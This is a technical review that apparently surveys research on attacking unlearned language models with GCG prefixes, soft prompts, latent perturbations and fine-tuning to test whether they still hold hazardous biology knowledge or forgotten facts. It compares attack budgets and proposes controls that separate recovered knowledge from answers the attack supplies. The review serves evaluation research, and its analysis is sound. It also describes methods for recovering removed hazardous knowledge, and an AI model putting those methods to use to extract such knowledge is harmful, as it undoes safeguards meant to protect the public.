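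They then trained tiny transformers on lists of digits to test this in practice. After full fine-tuning, a model that had learned to sort in ascending order could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, compared with 0% using a prefix. Another model had been trained on four tasks in equal proportion, with no indication of which one to do, and a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a larger model could combine two known tasks, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it could not learn to count how often each digit occurred.

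These results are consistent with those on random strings. Sorting in descending order means giving the right output for every new list, which takes a procedure that the model lacks. Producing a fixed answer to a fixed question only requires the model to turn a vector into text, and Kuratov and colleagues showed that ordinary language models can already do that with hundreds of random words. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if a prefix fails to teach a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills involved. Even if this is true, a soft prompt that produces a fact does not show that the model had learned it.

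Other work supports the idea that prompts mainly select among existing abilities. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which task from the training distribution it is facing. On this view, some tasks are out of reach of any prompt and require changing the weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no soft prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer memorize certain sets of examples. Its example is a pair of inputs that share a token but need different outputs. A universal soft prompt may face similar limits because it has to work for many questions at once, while one fitted to a single question has no second example to conflict with.

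The limits are also weaker than they sound. Petrov and colleagues note that their proofs don't necessarily cover soft prompts placed after the question, where both Chen and colleagues and *Soft Prompt Threats* put them. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes do change attention patterns considerably in real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. This disagreement may be partly about definitions, because a prefix that takes most of the attention changes the overall pattern a lot even if the relative attention among the other words stays the same.

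Two later papers go further and prove that a soft prompt or prefix can in principle control everything a suitable network does. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that soft prompts can make a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. That network has learned nothing, so the function must come from the prompt. The proof shows only that such prompts exist, and they may be very long or contain very large numbers. But it means that one cannot, in general, infer what a model's weights contain from what it does when prompted.

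### Targets with and without the answer

Chen and colleagues present their audit as an instance of the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats*, but that attack's target was only an affirmative opening. The table orders the targets used against unlearned models by how much of the tested answer they reveal.

| Target | Used by | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The same affirmative opening for every question | *Soft Prompt Threats* on TOFU | Nothing |
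| An opening written for each question, without the answer | *Soft Prompt Threats* on Harry Potter; Li and colleagues | Possibly a hint, such as whether the answer is a name |
| The original model's activations on a few questions | Łucki and colleagues | Possibly the answers to those questions |
| Correct answers to other questions | Yuan and colleagues in their harder settings; *Mechanistic Unlearning* | Style, and any facts the questions share |
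| Other passages from the same book | *Soft Prompt Threats* on Llama-3-8B | Style, and characters' names |
| The complete answer | Chen and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues in their easiest setting | Everything |

The random-string experiment shows why the target matters. If the target had been "Sure, the string is" and the model had to supply the characters, the gradient would have contained no information about the string, and no number of soft tokens or iterations would have helped. The gradient also contained no information about the names that the Harry Potter model produced under attack.

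Chen and colleagues' result therefore invalidates audits that use the complete answer as the target. It does not refute the findings in *Soft Prompt Threats*, where the attack targets an affirmative opening instead, but those findings have other weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether targeting an affirmative opening makes the model invent more answers, some of which could be right by chance.

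Attacks that target only part of an answer are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues think that part of an answer may be enough to make the model produce the rest. If an attacker targets the first half and the model supplies the second half correctly, only the second half can count as evidence, and the first half may make the second easy to guess. Chen and colleagues also suggest that token attacks might suit audits better because such attacks are less able to force a particular text. However, they doubt that forcing only the opening would recover a specific passage.

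Chen and colleagues report only attacks that target the complete answer, although they had the TOFU models needed to test an audit that targets only its opening.

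## Attack budgets and how to compare them

An attack's budget covers everything the attacker may use or know, including how much of the answer they know. Each part of the budget varies widely between papers, so a higher recovery score may only reflect a larger budget.

### The parts of a budget

A full description of an attack's budget includes the length of the optimized input, the number of optimization steps and restarts, the number of outputs scored, any limit on perturbation size, the attacker's access to the weights or to the original model, and what the attacker knows about the answer. The table lists these for three optimized attacks and for the plain sampling that Schwinn and colleagues ran as a baseline.

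| Part of the budget | Łucki and colleagues: enhanced GCG | Schwinn and colleagues: soft tokens | Chen and colleagues: soft tokens | Schwinn and colleagues: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized input | At least 100 tokens | 1, 5 or 20 soft tokens | 1 to 16 soft tokens | None |
| Steps | Not reported | 100 | Up to 3,000 at each length | None |
| Restarts | Not reported | None mentioned | Five runs, averaged | None |
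| Outputs scored per question | One letter | Up to 100, or 3,200 with all layers | Success or failure of each search | 100 |
| Size limit | Real tokens only | None | None stated | Not applicable |
| Model access for the search | Weights, plus the original model | Weights | Weights | Outputs only |
| Knowledge of the answer | Original model's answers to six test questions | For scoring only | Complete answer as the target | For scoring and for choosing the temperature |

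Dang and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of enhanced GCG on an RMU model and recovered almost nothing. We can't tell whether their search was shorter than the one that reached 53.9%, because the step count for that one is missing.

The unreported number of restarts matters less. Łucki and colleagues produced at least 24 prefixes. If 24 prefixes were equally good, picking the one that scored best on the test itself would add less than three points by chance, compared with the 24-point gain they reported.

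Even when papers report steps, the computation per step can differ greatly. One step of GCG typically takes one backward pass through the model and 512 forward passes, while one step on soft tokens takes one of each. A single search by Chen and colleagues could take up to 15,000 steps, because it could try five lengths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 soft tokens). Schwinn and colleagues used 100 steps, but if they scored the output after every step, as their appendix says, they also generated 10,000 tokens per question and spent most of their computation on checking answers. The sampling baseline generates about as much text, if its samples are as long, but needs no gradients.

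Access to the original model can make an attack much more effective. Łucki and colleagues measured this effect for direction removal. When they computed the directions using the original Zephyr, the RMU model scored 64.9% on WMDP's biology questions. With the unlearned model alone, they contrasted hazardous prompts with harmless text and reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the text. For NPO, the original model gave no clear advantage, as the score was 45.7% with it and 49.4% or 42.2% without it.

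### Counting bits

Tokens and soft tokens can be compared by how much information an optimized input can carry. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits. The last column of the table converts each bit count into the equivalent number of tokens from that vocabulary.

| Item | Bits | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix of 20 tokens | 299 | 20 |
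| Prefix of 100 tokens | 1,497 | 100 |
| Random string of 150 printable characters | 983 | 66 |
| Random string of 400 printable characters | 2,622 | 175 |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each | 65,536 | 4,379 |

A model that always picks its most likely next token produces exactly one output for each input. There are about 2²⁹⁹ suffixes of 20 tokens and 2⁹⁸³ random strings of 150 characters, so 20-token suffixes can produce almost none of these strings, however long the search. A single vector can nominally hold more than sixty times the information in such a string, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that one soft token was enough.

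Short answers take far fewer bits to encode. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, and a three-token name takes at most 45. Even a 20-token suffix could therefore encode the answer to most questions in these benchmarks.

The figure of 65,536 bits is an upper limit, because it treats every setting of the vector as a separate message. A tiny change to one number will usually leave the output unchanged, so many settings amount to the same message. The search may also be unable to reach most settings. In the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, each number moves up or down by 0.001 a hundred times, so from a fixed starting point it can end at only 101 values. That limits a soft token to 4,096 × log₂ 101, or about 27,300 bits.

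Measured capacity is lower still. The vectors that Kuratov and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B also had 4,096 numbers, but removed only 4,500 to 4,900 bits of uncertainty about a text, around 7% of the nominal figure. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) runs a similar experiment, adding tokens to the text one at a time until the vector no longer reproduces it perfectly. It finds that the frozen model reading the vector limits how much the vector can hold.

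*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) measured how many bits of input an attacker must control to determine one bit of output. The ratio was between about 16 and 25 for models whose sizes spanned two orders of magnitude, and it was similar for tokens and activations. The vectors from Kuratov and colleagues have about 14 nominal bits of input per bit of output, which is fairly close for such a different experiment. At a ratio of 16 to 25, a 20-token suffix would control 12 to 19 bits, or about one arbitrary token. GCG seems to have done better than that when it forced whole sentences with 20 tokens, so the ratio may not hold for ordinary language.

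In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Zhili Feng and colleagues use a bit count to question the result of enhanced GCG. They estimate that storing the correct options for 55% of WMDP's biology questions would take about 1,430 bits. A 100-token prefix carries about 1,500 bits, so the prefix itself might contain the answers.

Their estimate is too high, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right for free and the prefix doesn't have to record which ones it gets right. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question for choosing correctly among four equally likely options with probability q:

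2 − H(q) − (1 − q) · log₂ 3

Here H(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability q. At 53.9% accuracy, the formula gives 0.27 bits per question, or about 350 bits for all 1,273 questions. The prefix's nominal capacity is four times that, which strengthens the objection. But if each bit of output takes 16 to 25 bits of input, the prefix would control only 60 to 94 bits, which is too few.

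To put answers into a model, an attack needs a source for them as well as the capacity to hold them. The search used the original model's answers and activations on six questions. It seems unlikely that these revealed the answers to more than 1,200 others, though counting bits can't rule it out. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluations disclose an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information an attack may put into the model.

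### The shortest prompt that produces a text

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues make the attacker's budget itself the measurement. Their adversarial compression ratio for a text y is

length of y / length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y

with both lengths in tokens. They count a text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. A 24-token sentence that a 4-token prompt produces has a ratio of 6. If the shortest prompt has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8, and the prompt may have supplied the whole sentence. By this standard, GCG's success in forcing target strings that averaged 16 tokens with 20-token prompts is no evidence of memorization.

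Trying every prompt is impossible, so Schwarzschild and colleagues search with GCG. The search starts from five random tokens and runs for up to 200 steps. If the model outputs the target text, the search restarts with one fewer token. Otherwise, it restarts with five more tokens and a 20% higher step limit. On a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, this takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on one GPU.

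The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but never too high. A high ratio is therefore better evidence of memorization than a low ratio is of its absence. But a high ratio can also occur without memorization. For example, a short request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a long text that the model doesn't need to have memorized.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the measure on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. For 100 random sequences of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than its target. They also found none for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, which is a more demanding check because news prose is much easier to predict than random tokens. In contrast, Pythia-1.4B had memorized 47% of famous quotations, with an average ratio of 1.17.

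When ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, the memorized share fell to 11%, so the measure mostly detects exact wording. This suits copyright disputes, but a model could have learned a fact and still fail the test on any given sentence that states it.

The threshold also matters, since far fewer texts count as memorized if the ratio has to exceed the one achieved by SMAZ, a general-purpose compression program for short strings. Replacing GCG with a random search produced slightly longer prompts but the same overall pattern, so the results do not depend on GCG's gradients.

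A ratio of lengths would be meaningless for soft tokens, because one vector can hold hundreds of tokens. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* instead looks for soft prompts that reproduce the text and are sparse, meaning that most of their numbers are zero. It proposes this as a less compute-intensive substitute for the search over tokens.

### Compression after unlearning

Schwarzschild and colleagues first tested a case where nothing could have been forgotten. They instructed Llama-2-7B-Chat not to give famous quotations, and it refused to give them. The compression search still found short prompts for all five quotations they tried. The average compression ratio was 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. They also write that the instruction made compression slightly harder, so they probably swapped the two numbers.

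They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on TOFU and used gradient ascent to make it forget 5% of the data. After 16 steps the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but the search could still compress a considerable share of them. Exact completion is an easy test for an unlearned model to pass, because it only has to get one word of the answer wrong.

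The Harry Potter model did worse. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that it had memorized nearly as much text from the books as the original Llama-2. They also ran an attack that forced affirmative openings without using the answers, which drew out 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. Attacking both models is a useful control that Schwinn and colleagues did not report. But Schwarzschild and colleagues don't give the attack's length, steps or number of attempts, so their 50% cannot be compared with the 30.9% from Schwinn and colleagues.

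Feng and colleagues applied the ratio to unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B in 2025. For the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP, they searched for the shortest suffix that made the model write out the correct answer, allowing up to 20 tokens and 350 steps. The table gives the median ratios. The RMU model had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, and none of the models had unlearned chemistry.

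| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| RMU | 1.25 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| NPO on biology | 1.58 | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| NPO on cybersecurity | 2.00 | 2.75 | 1.63 |

RMU halved the biology ratio and left chemistry unchanged, so by this measure it removed more than NPO and did less damage elsewhere. The NPO results look more like general damage, because the model that had unlearned biology lost more on cybersecurity than the model that had unlearned cybersecurity.

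Every median is above 1, but that doesn't mean the models had memorized most of the answers. Schwarzschild and colleagues validated this threshold for prompts that a search had built from scratch. Here the suffix follows a question that already narrows down the answer, and the ratio counts only the suffix. If the prompt also listed the four options, which the paper does not specify, the suffix had to supply only 2 bits. The ratios are therefore more reliable for comparing models than as absolute values.

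Even those comparisons depend on the scoring. On the same writing task, NPO raised the share of questions for which the search found a short enough suffix but lowered the median ratio. When Feng and colleagues instead scored the model's choice among the four letters, both methods lowered the success rate slightly.

### Eleven attacks on the same models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of attacks under the same conditions, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each training run. Adding one public model brought the total to 65, and they ran the same 11 attacks on each.

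Five attacks change only the text: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST (a search guided by how probable the text is), PAIR (a search in which another language model proposes the prompts), and a human-written prompt. The other six change the model's internals. One perturbs the embeddings of the standard line that introduces the questions, and another perturbs that line's layer 5 activations, both within a size limit. The remaining four are pruning, which removes the least important weights, and three kinds of fine-tuning.

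Che and colleagues made every attack universal, so that its success would reflect knowledge in the model rather than answers forced for each question separately. They optimized the input-space attacks on 64 biology questions that they kept out of the evaluation. They also placed BEAST's tokens between the question and its options, because a search with access to the options might have copied answers into the string.

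The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each of several methods. Representation rerouting pushes activations on forget-set text away from their original directions, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
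| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The first row shows the original model, a control that most attack papers lack. A good prompt raised its score by 5 points, so part of the 8-point gain on RMU may be unrelated to unlearning. Across all eight methods, text attacks added between 1 and 14 points, and tampering added between 8 and 47. TAR's resistance is not very meaningful, because the TAR model often struggled to write fluently.

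Fine-tuning was especially effective and required the least compute of the optimized attacks. Che and colleagues report that it used 1 to 16 forward and backward passes, though their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps. The embedding and latent perturbations each used 600 forward and 600 backward passes. GCG used 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes but only 10 to 50 backward passes.

That is a very small budget for GCG: 10 to 50 steps, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used and the 2,500 that Li and colleagues ran without success. The wide gap between text attacks and tampering is therefore partly due to the short token search, since tampering methods need few steps. A longer search, or one that matched the original model's activations, might have narrowed the gap.

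Che and colleagues also asked whether evaluators can use tampering to predict how vulnerable a model is to text attacks that nobody has tried yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Embedding and latent perturbations were less useful as an upper bound on the success of text attacks, but models vulnerable to them also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks.

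For a stricter test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied an attack that most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Of the other kinds of tampering, only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly predicted the hidden attack's success; embedding and latent perturbations did not. Nearly all the models come from eight training runs on one base model, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 separately trained models would.

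Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicts the result of the worst text attack raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results help because a second text attack adds little information to the first. Across the 65 models, the success rates of different text attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another.

### Who has which budget

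People who use a model through a company's interface can usually send only text. They can rephrase a question, sample many answers, or paste in a string that someone else has optimized. They cannot compute gradients or insert soft tokens, so they cannot use an embedding-space attack directly.

Users of a hosted copy can still use a token attack, because a prefix that someone else found on an open model could circulate among them. According to Łucki and colleagues, the search behind enhanced GCG doesn't need the forget set, since prompts that the unlearned model refuses to answer are enough.

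Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. This may be the more dangerous kind of access for unlearned knowledge, given how few fine-tuning steps Che and colleagues needed to recover it.

Anyone who downloads open weights, or steals closed ones, can run every attack described here, but will usually prefer fine-tuning because it recovers more of the unlearned knowledge. Soft prompts use less memory. Against a model trained to refuse harmful requests, Schwinn and colleagues matched 50 iterations of fine-tuning with 30 iterations of a universal soft prompt, using a quarter of the memory.

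The developer's own auditors have the largest budget. They have the original model, the forget set and the correct answers, and can sometimes retrain a model for comparison. Only they have much reason to run an attack that targets the complete answer, because an outsider who already had the answer would not need to extract it.

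## Controls that separate recovered knowledge from supplied answers

Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if an attacker can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning on data largely unrelated to the target knowledge. Restricting the data keeps fine-tuning from teaching the model the answers. They don't restrict the input, reasoning that an attack that leaves the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge the weights still hold. The soft tokens that produced random strings show that this isn't true in general, so optimized inputs need a restriction too. There are several ways to impose one.

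### A reference that never learned the answers

The most direct control is to run the same attack, with the same budget, on a never-trained reference. Anything the reference gets right under attack comes from the attack, from guessing or from general knowledge. Only the excess counts as evidence of retained knowledge:

excess = attacked score of the unlearned model − attacked score of the reference

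Chen and colleagues ran this control on TOFU and found that their attack was supplying the answers. But the control doesn't work if the attack is too strong. If soft tokens force every answer out of both the unlearned model and the reference, the excess is zero whether the unlearned model forgot everything or nothing. A small excess is evidence of forgetting only if the same attack extracts more answers from a model that clearly has the knowledge than from the reference.

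In practice, a reference model is hard to find. WMDP comes without one, but the models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained for *Deep Ignorance* could serve as references. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed text about dual-use biology. Their filter starts from 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's forget documents. The strong version drops every document that contains at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weak version restores flagged documents in the last stage of training if a classifier labels them harmless.

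The table gives their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions in per cent. The "shortcut" questions are the 405 that three other language models all answered correctly from the four options without seeing the question.

| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

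The filtered models score about 40%, well above the 25% that attack papers usually treat as the floor. The RMU version of Zephyr scores only 29.9%, although the original Zephyr is stronger than the unfiltered model. A Zephyr retrained without the hazardous papers would probably score at least 40%. If so, RMU pushes the score too low to meet the retraining standard, and an attack that raises it from 30% to 40% may only be repairing damage caused by RMU.

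The filtered models are an imperfect reference. The filter removes many documents outside the forget set and probably misses some relevant ones, and no filtered version of Zephyr or Llama exists. A clean test would apply RMU or NPO to the unfiltered model, then attack both the resulting model and the filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar experiment with circuit breaking, the representation rerouting method that Che and colleagues also tested.

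### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues used universal GCG, a prompt with 16 worked examples, and a latent attack that perturbs activations at five layers, including layer 0. The layer 0 version is much like an embedding-space attack. They optimized each perturbation for 64 steps to make the model answer 32 questions correctly, and excluded those questions from the evaluation.

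The latent attack was "surprisingly effective" on the filtered models when they answered by choosing a letter. It failed in a cloze format, where the model gets the question without the options and the evaluator picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the perturbation. The cloze test also leaves less room for improvement, since even the unfiltered model scores only 36.3% on it. Still, the multiple-choice result is the best evidence that an attack can raise scores on unseen questions in a model that never learned most of the material.

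None of these attacks consistently separated the suppressed models from the ignorant ones. The filtered models resisted GCG better on average, while the circuit-broken models resisted worked examples better. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did separate them, because it quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This also supports Łucki and colleagues' argument from fine-tuning on unrelated data, since it shows that such data doesn't teach an ignorant model the answers.

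The filtered models also did well on a separate test that gave them a paper's abstract containing the answer. A model that has not learned a fact can still use it when ordinary text in the input supplies it.

### Questions the optimization never saw

One control is to optimize a single universal input on some questions and test it on others. The answers to the test questions never enter the loss, so the attack can't supply them. This control needs no reference model, and the best-known universal result passes it.

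The enhanced GCG prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%, or from about 381 correct answers to 686. Listing the 305 extra answers at two bits each would take 610 bits, which would fit in a 100-token prefix, so the bit count doesn't rule out that the prefix encodes the answers.

What excludes it is where the search got its information. The loss used six questions, the original model's answers to them, and the activations of both models on that text. The search never processed the other 1,267 questions, so nothing in the loss rewarded a prefix for storing their answers. A few may share facts with the six, but hardly hundreds. Leaving out the six questions barely changes the result, because even if the prefix fixed all of them, the score on the rest is

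(686 − 6) / 1,267 = 53.7%

Choosing the best prefix by its test score can also leak test answers into the attack. But a choice among the 24 prefixes that Łucki and colleagues compared conveys at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, enough to give the answers to about two four-option questions. A lucky pick could explain only a small part of the gain, and choosing the prefix on a separate validation set would prevent this leak.

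### Test-taking shortcuts

Testing a prefix on held-out questions rules out the possibility that it stores their answers, but it could still improve the model's guessing. It could push the model towards a rule that works across the whole test, such as choosing the longest answer, which O'Brien and colleagues found scores 46% on WMDP. The three models that were given only the answer options scored between 50.1% and 54.7%, a range that includes the attacked RMU model's 53.9%.

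They are much larger than Zephyr and may have used some biology to judge the options, so Zephyr may not be able to match them. But the shortcut questions could account for most of the gain. If the unattacked RMU model answers 30% of the 405 shortcut questions correctly, the prefix could correct up to about 284 more, close to its total gain of 305. Scoring the prefix separately on the shortcut questions and the other 868 would show how much of the gain comes from each group, but Łucki and colleagues published before that split existed.

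Practice with the multiple-choice format is a weaker explanation. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on the 868 harder questions rose by only two points, with or without filtering. An optimized prefix might still exploit a trick that ordinary practice does not.

Other results on the same RMU checkpoint show that it kept the knowledge, which the prefix score alone can't establish. Direction removal brought the score to 64.7%, ten points above the best score from the options alone, and breaking up the trigger words also recovered nearly everything. Neither method fitted anything to the test answers. The prefix therefore probably recovered some of the knowledge, though perhaps less than its 24-point gain suggests.

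An even simpler input provides evidence that ELM leaves knowledge in the model. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) added Hindi filler text to the biology questions, and an ELM model that had averaged around 30% reached 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr. The filler wasn't optimized, so it can't contain the answers, and choosing it as the best of several rephrasings conveys very little information about them.

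### The case that tests inject knowledge

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that attacks can supply the knowledge they appear to recover. Besides the bit count for the enhanced GCG prefix, Feng and colleagues report an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not undergone unlearning. They fine-tuned a copy on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimized an enhanced GCG prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. Adding the prefix before the test questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

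They conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge about the forget set. The result doesn't establish this, because the held-out argument applies here too. The copy had memorized all the answers, but the search used only seven questions, so it is hard to see how the other answers would get into the prefix. A shortcut seems more likely. The small model started below 46%, the score from always choosing the longest answer, so it had plenty of room to improve without learning any biology. Optimizing a prefix on a copy that had never seen the test would show whether the memorized answers mattered. Scoring the prefix on unrelated multiple-choice questions would test for a shortcut.

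Either way, a rise in score does not by itself show that an attack recovered unlearned knowledge, because a prefix added 14 points even though nothing had been unlearned from this model. An attack paper should therefore also report how its prefix affects the original model.

A second experiment by Feng and colleagues shows a weakness in held-out questions on TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Accuracy rose considerably on the remaining questions, even though the invented authors are unrelated. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, meaning patterns in the dataset that give away answers without knowledge of the facts. A universal soft prompt could learn the same patterns. Using a reference model never trained on TOFU revealed this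 problem, which holding out questions had missed.

They also report that results depend on the answer format. With the enhanced GCG prefix, the RMU model scores 53.9% when it answers with letters and 26.3% when they check the answers it writes. The gap could come from a shortcut that works only on lists of options, or from RMU's noise returning as the model writes. The two scores also have different ceilings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without unlearning, drops from 72.4% to 46.3% when O'Brien and colleagues switch it to the cloze format. The 26.3% is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, but it is a good reason not to treat the letter score as a measure of what a user could extract.

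Feng and colleagues propose two principles for evaluating unlearning. *Minimal information injection* means adding as little information to the model as possible, and *downstream task awareness* means testing the model in the ways people will use it. They also recommend disclosing the injection budget, reporting leakage across several answer formats, and using memorization tests, which set a high bar for showing that a text was retained. If a text still counts as memorized after unlearning, then unlearning has failed, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the text was forgotten.

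The principles are sensible, but minimizing the number of bits is too crude a rule. A long universal prefix fitted to six questions contains far more bits than a three-token suffix that spells out a name, yet the suffix is the one that reveals the answer. The rule should instead limit how much the input reveals about the tested answers, which is close to the condition that Łucki and colleagues already place on fine-tuning data.

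### Changing the target

Where every question needs its own attack, there are no held-out questions, so the controls have to work through the target.

*Soft Prompt Threats* kept the answer out of the target, so the optimization did not reward encoding it in the soft-token vectors. This control does not rule out lucky guesses or answers that the affirmative opening would elicit without any soft tokens.

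An auditor who wants to use complete answers as attack targets can also target equally plausible wrong answers. Suppose each question has one correct answer and five false ones of similar length and style, and the auditor runs the same search on all six. If the model retained no knowledge of the correct answers, they should have the lowest final loss on about one question in six. That is about seven questions out of 40, and 12 or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. This test can be informative even when the attack is strong enough to produce any answer, because it compares how easily each answer was produced.

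False answers are seldom equally plausible, however. A model that knows nothing about an invented author may still find the true answer more natural, because somebody wrote the false ones to be false. The never-trained reference corrects for this. With L for the loss after a fixed number of steps, the quantity to compare across the two models is

advantage = average L(wrong answers) − L(correct answer)

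If an attack elicits true answers more easily than false ones, that suggests retained knowledge only when the gap is larger than in a reference model never trained on the forgotten data. TOFU's truth ratio also compares true and false answers, but without an attack. Soft tokens may blur the comparison because optimizing them can drive the loss close to zero for every short answer, true or false, so stopping the optimization early would help.

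### Replacing soft tokens with real ones

Replacing each soft token with the nearest vocabulary token cuts its nominal capacity from 65,536 bits to 15. The auditor can then read the input and check it for pieces of the answer, such as the first letters of "Durham" in the suffix from Yuan and colleagues. If a single real token unrelated to the books made the Harry Potter model name Hagrid's spider, it would be hard to argue that the token had supplied the name.

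Failure after conversion to real tokens is much weaker evidence than success. The nearest token may be far from the optimized vector, so rounding can break an attack that was retrieving real knowledge. The soft prompts that Schwinn and colleagues used against refusals stopped working after conversion, although those models certainly had the knowledge. Success isn't conclusive either, because a few real tokens can spell out a short answer.

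### Equal attempts

Every model in a comparison should have the same number of outputs scored, counting strings decoded from intermediate layers. Schwinn and colleagues gave the attacked Harry Potter model many attempts per question but gave the original model only one.

Allowing the same number of attempts removes the advantage of extra tries, but an attack can still succeed by guessing, so the never-trained reference model needs that number of attempts too. Another control is to make the attacker choose one answer without knowing which is right. *POPS* (2026), an attack on unlearned models that handle both images and text, runs several optimized prompts and uses perplexity to select among the results. Removing that selection step made recovery about 14% less effective. *POPS* also optimizes its prompts on data from outside the forgotten distribution, so the prompts are unlikely to contain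 the forgotten answers.

Other work from 2026 is less careful or measures something else. *The Geometry of Ignorance* scores its GCG attack on only five question-answer pairs, so each pair is worth 20 percentage points. Its test with worked examples counts a response as correct if its ROUGE-L score reaches 0.30. Llama-2-7B averaged above 0.30 in ROUGE-L recall on TOFU before it had learned any of the facts, so on similar questions this threshold would accept many answers from a model that doesn't know the facts.

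*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates residual knowledge with an information-theoretic measure and compares the estimate with attack success. The two correlate at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for direction removal. The measure is useful because it doesn't need an optimized prompt, but these correlations don't show how far to trust a soft-prompt attack. No published soft-prompt audit seems to combine a target without the answer, a never-trained reference and equal attempts.

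### Published results against the controls

The table shows how the main results fare. "Not run" means that the paper reports no such test.

| Result | Never-trained reference | Unseen questions | Tested answers kept out of the target | Equal attempts | Real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues: prefix on RMU | Not run | Passes | Passes, except on six questions | Passes | Passes |
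| Schwinn and colleagues: Harry Potter | Not run | Passes in a separate run | Passes | Fails | Not run |
| Schwinn and colleagues: TOFU | Not run | Passes in a separate run | Passes | Unclear | Not run |
| Chen and colleagues: TOFU | Fails | Not run | Fails | Passes | Not run |
| Yuan and colleagues: same questions | Not run | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Yuan and colleagues: other people | Not run | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
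| Che and colleagues: text attacks | Not run | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| O'Brien and colleagues: latent attack, letters | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Does not apply |

Both attacks tested with the reference control failed it, for different reasons. The soft tokens from Chen and colleagues contained the answers, while the latent attack by O'Brien and colleagues passed every other control that applied to it but still raised the scores of filtered models. Attacks that passed the other controls but weren't tested with the reference could have the same flaw. Che and colleagues came closest to checking for it, because they also attacked the original model and found that a good prompt added five points. None of the papers used plausible wrong answers as targets, although Chen and colleagues' results with random strings provide similar evidence.

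The Harry Potter result has more gaps in its table row than the enhanced GCG result, but some of its individual answers are more convincing. When the attack's target text doesn't contain the answer, a single correct answer that is an invented name, such as "Aragog", can be better evidence of recovered knowledge than a 24-point rise on a multiple-choice test.

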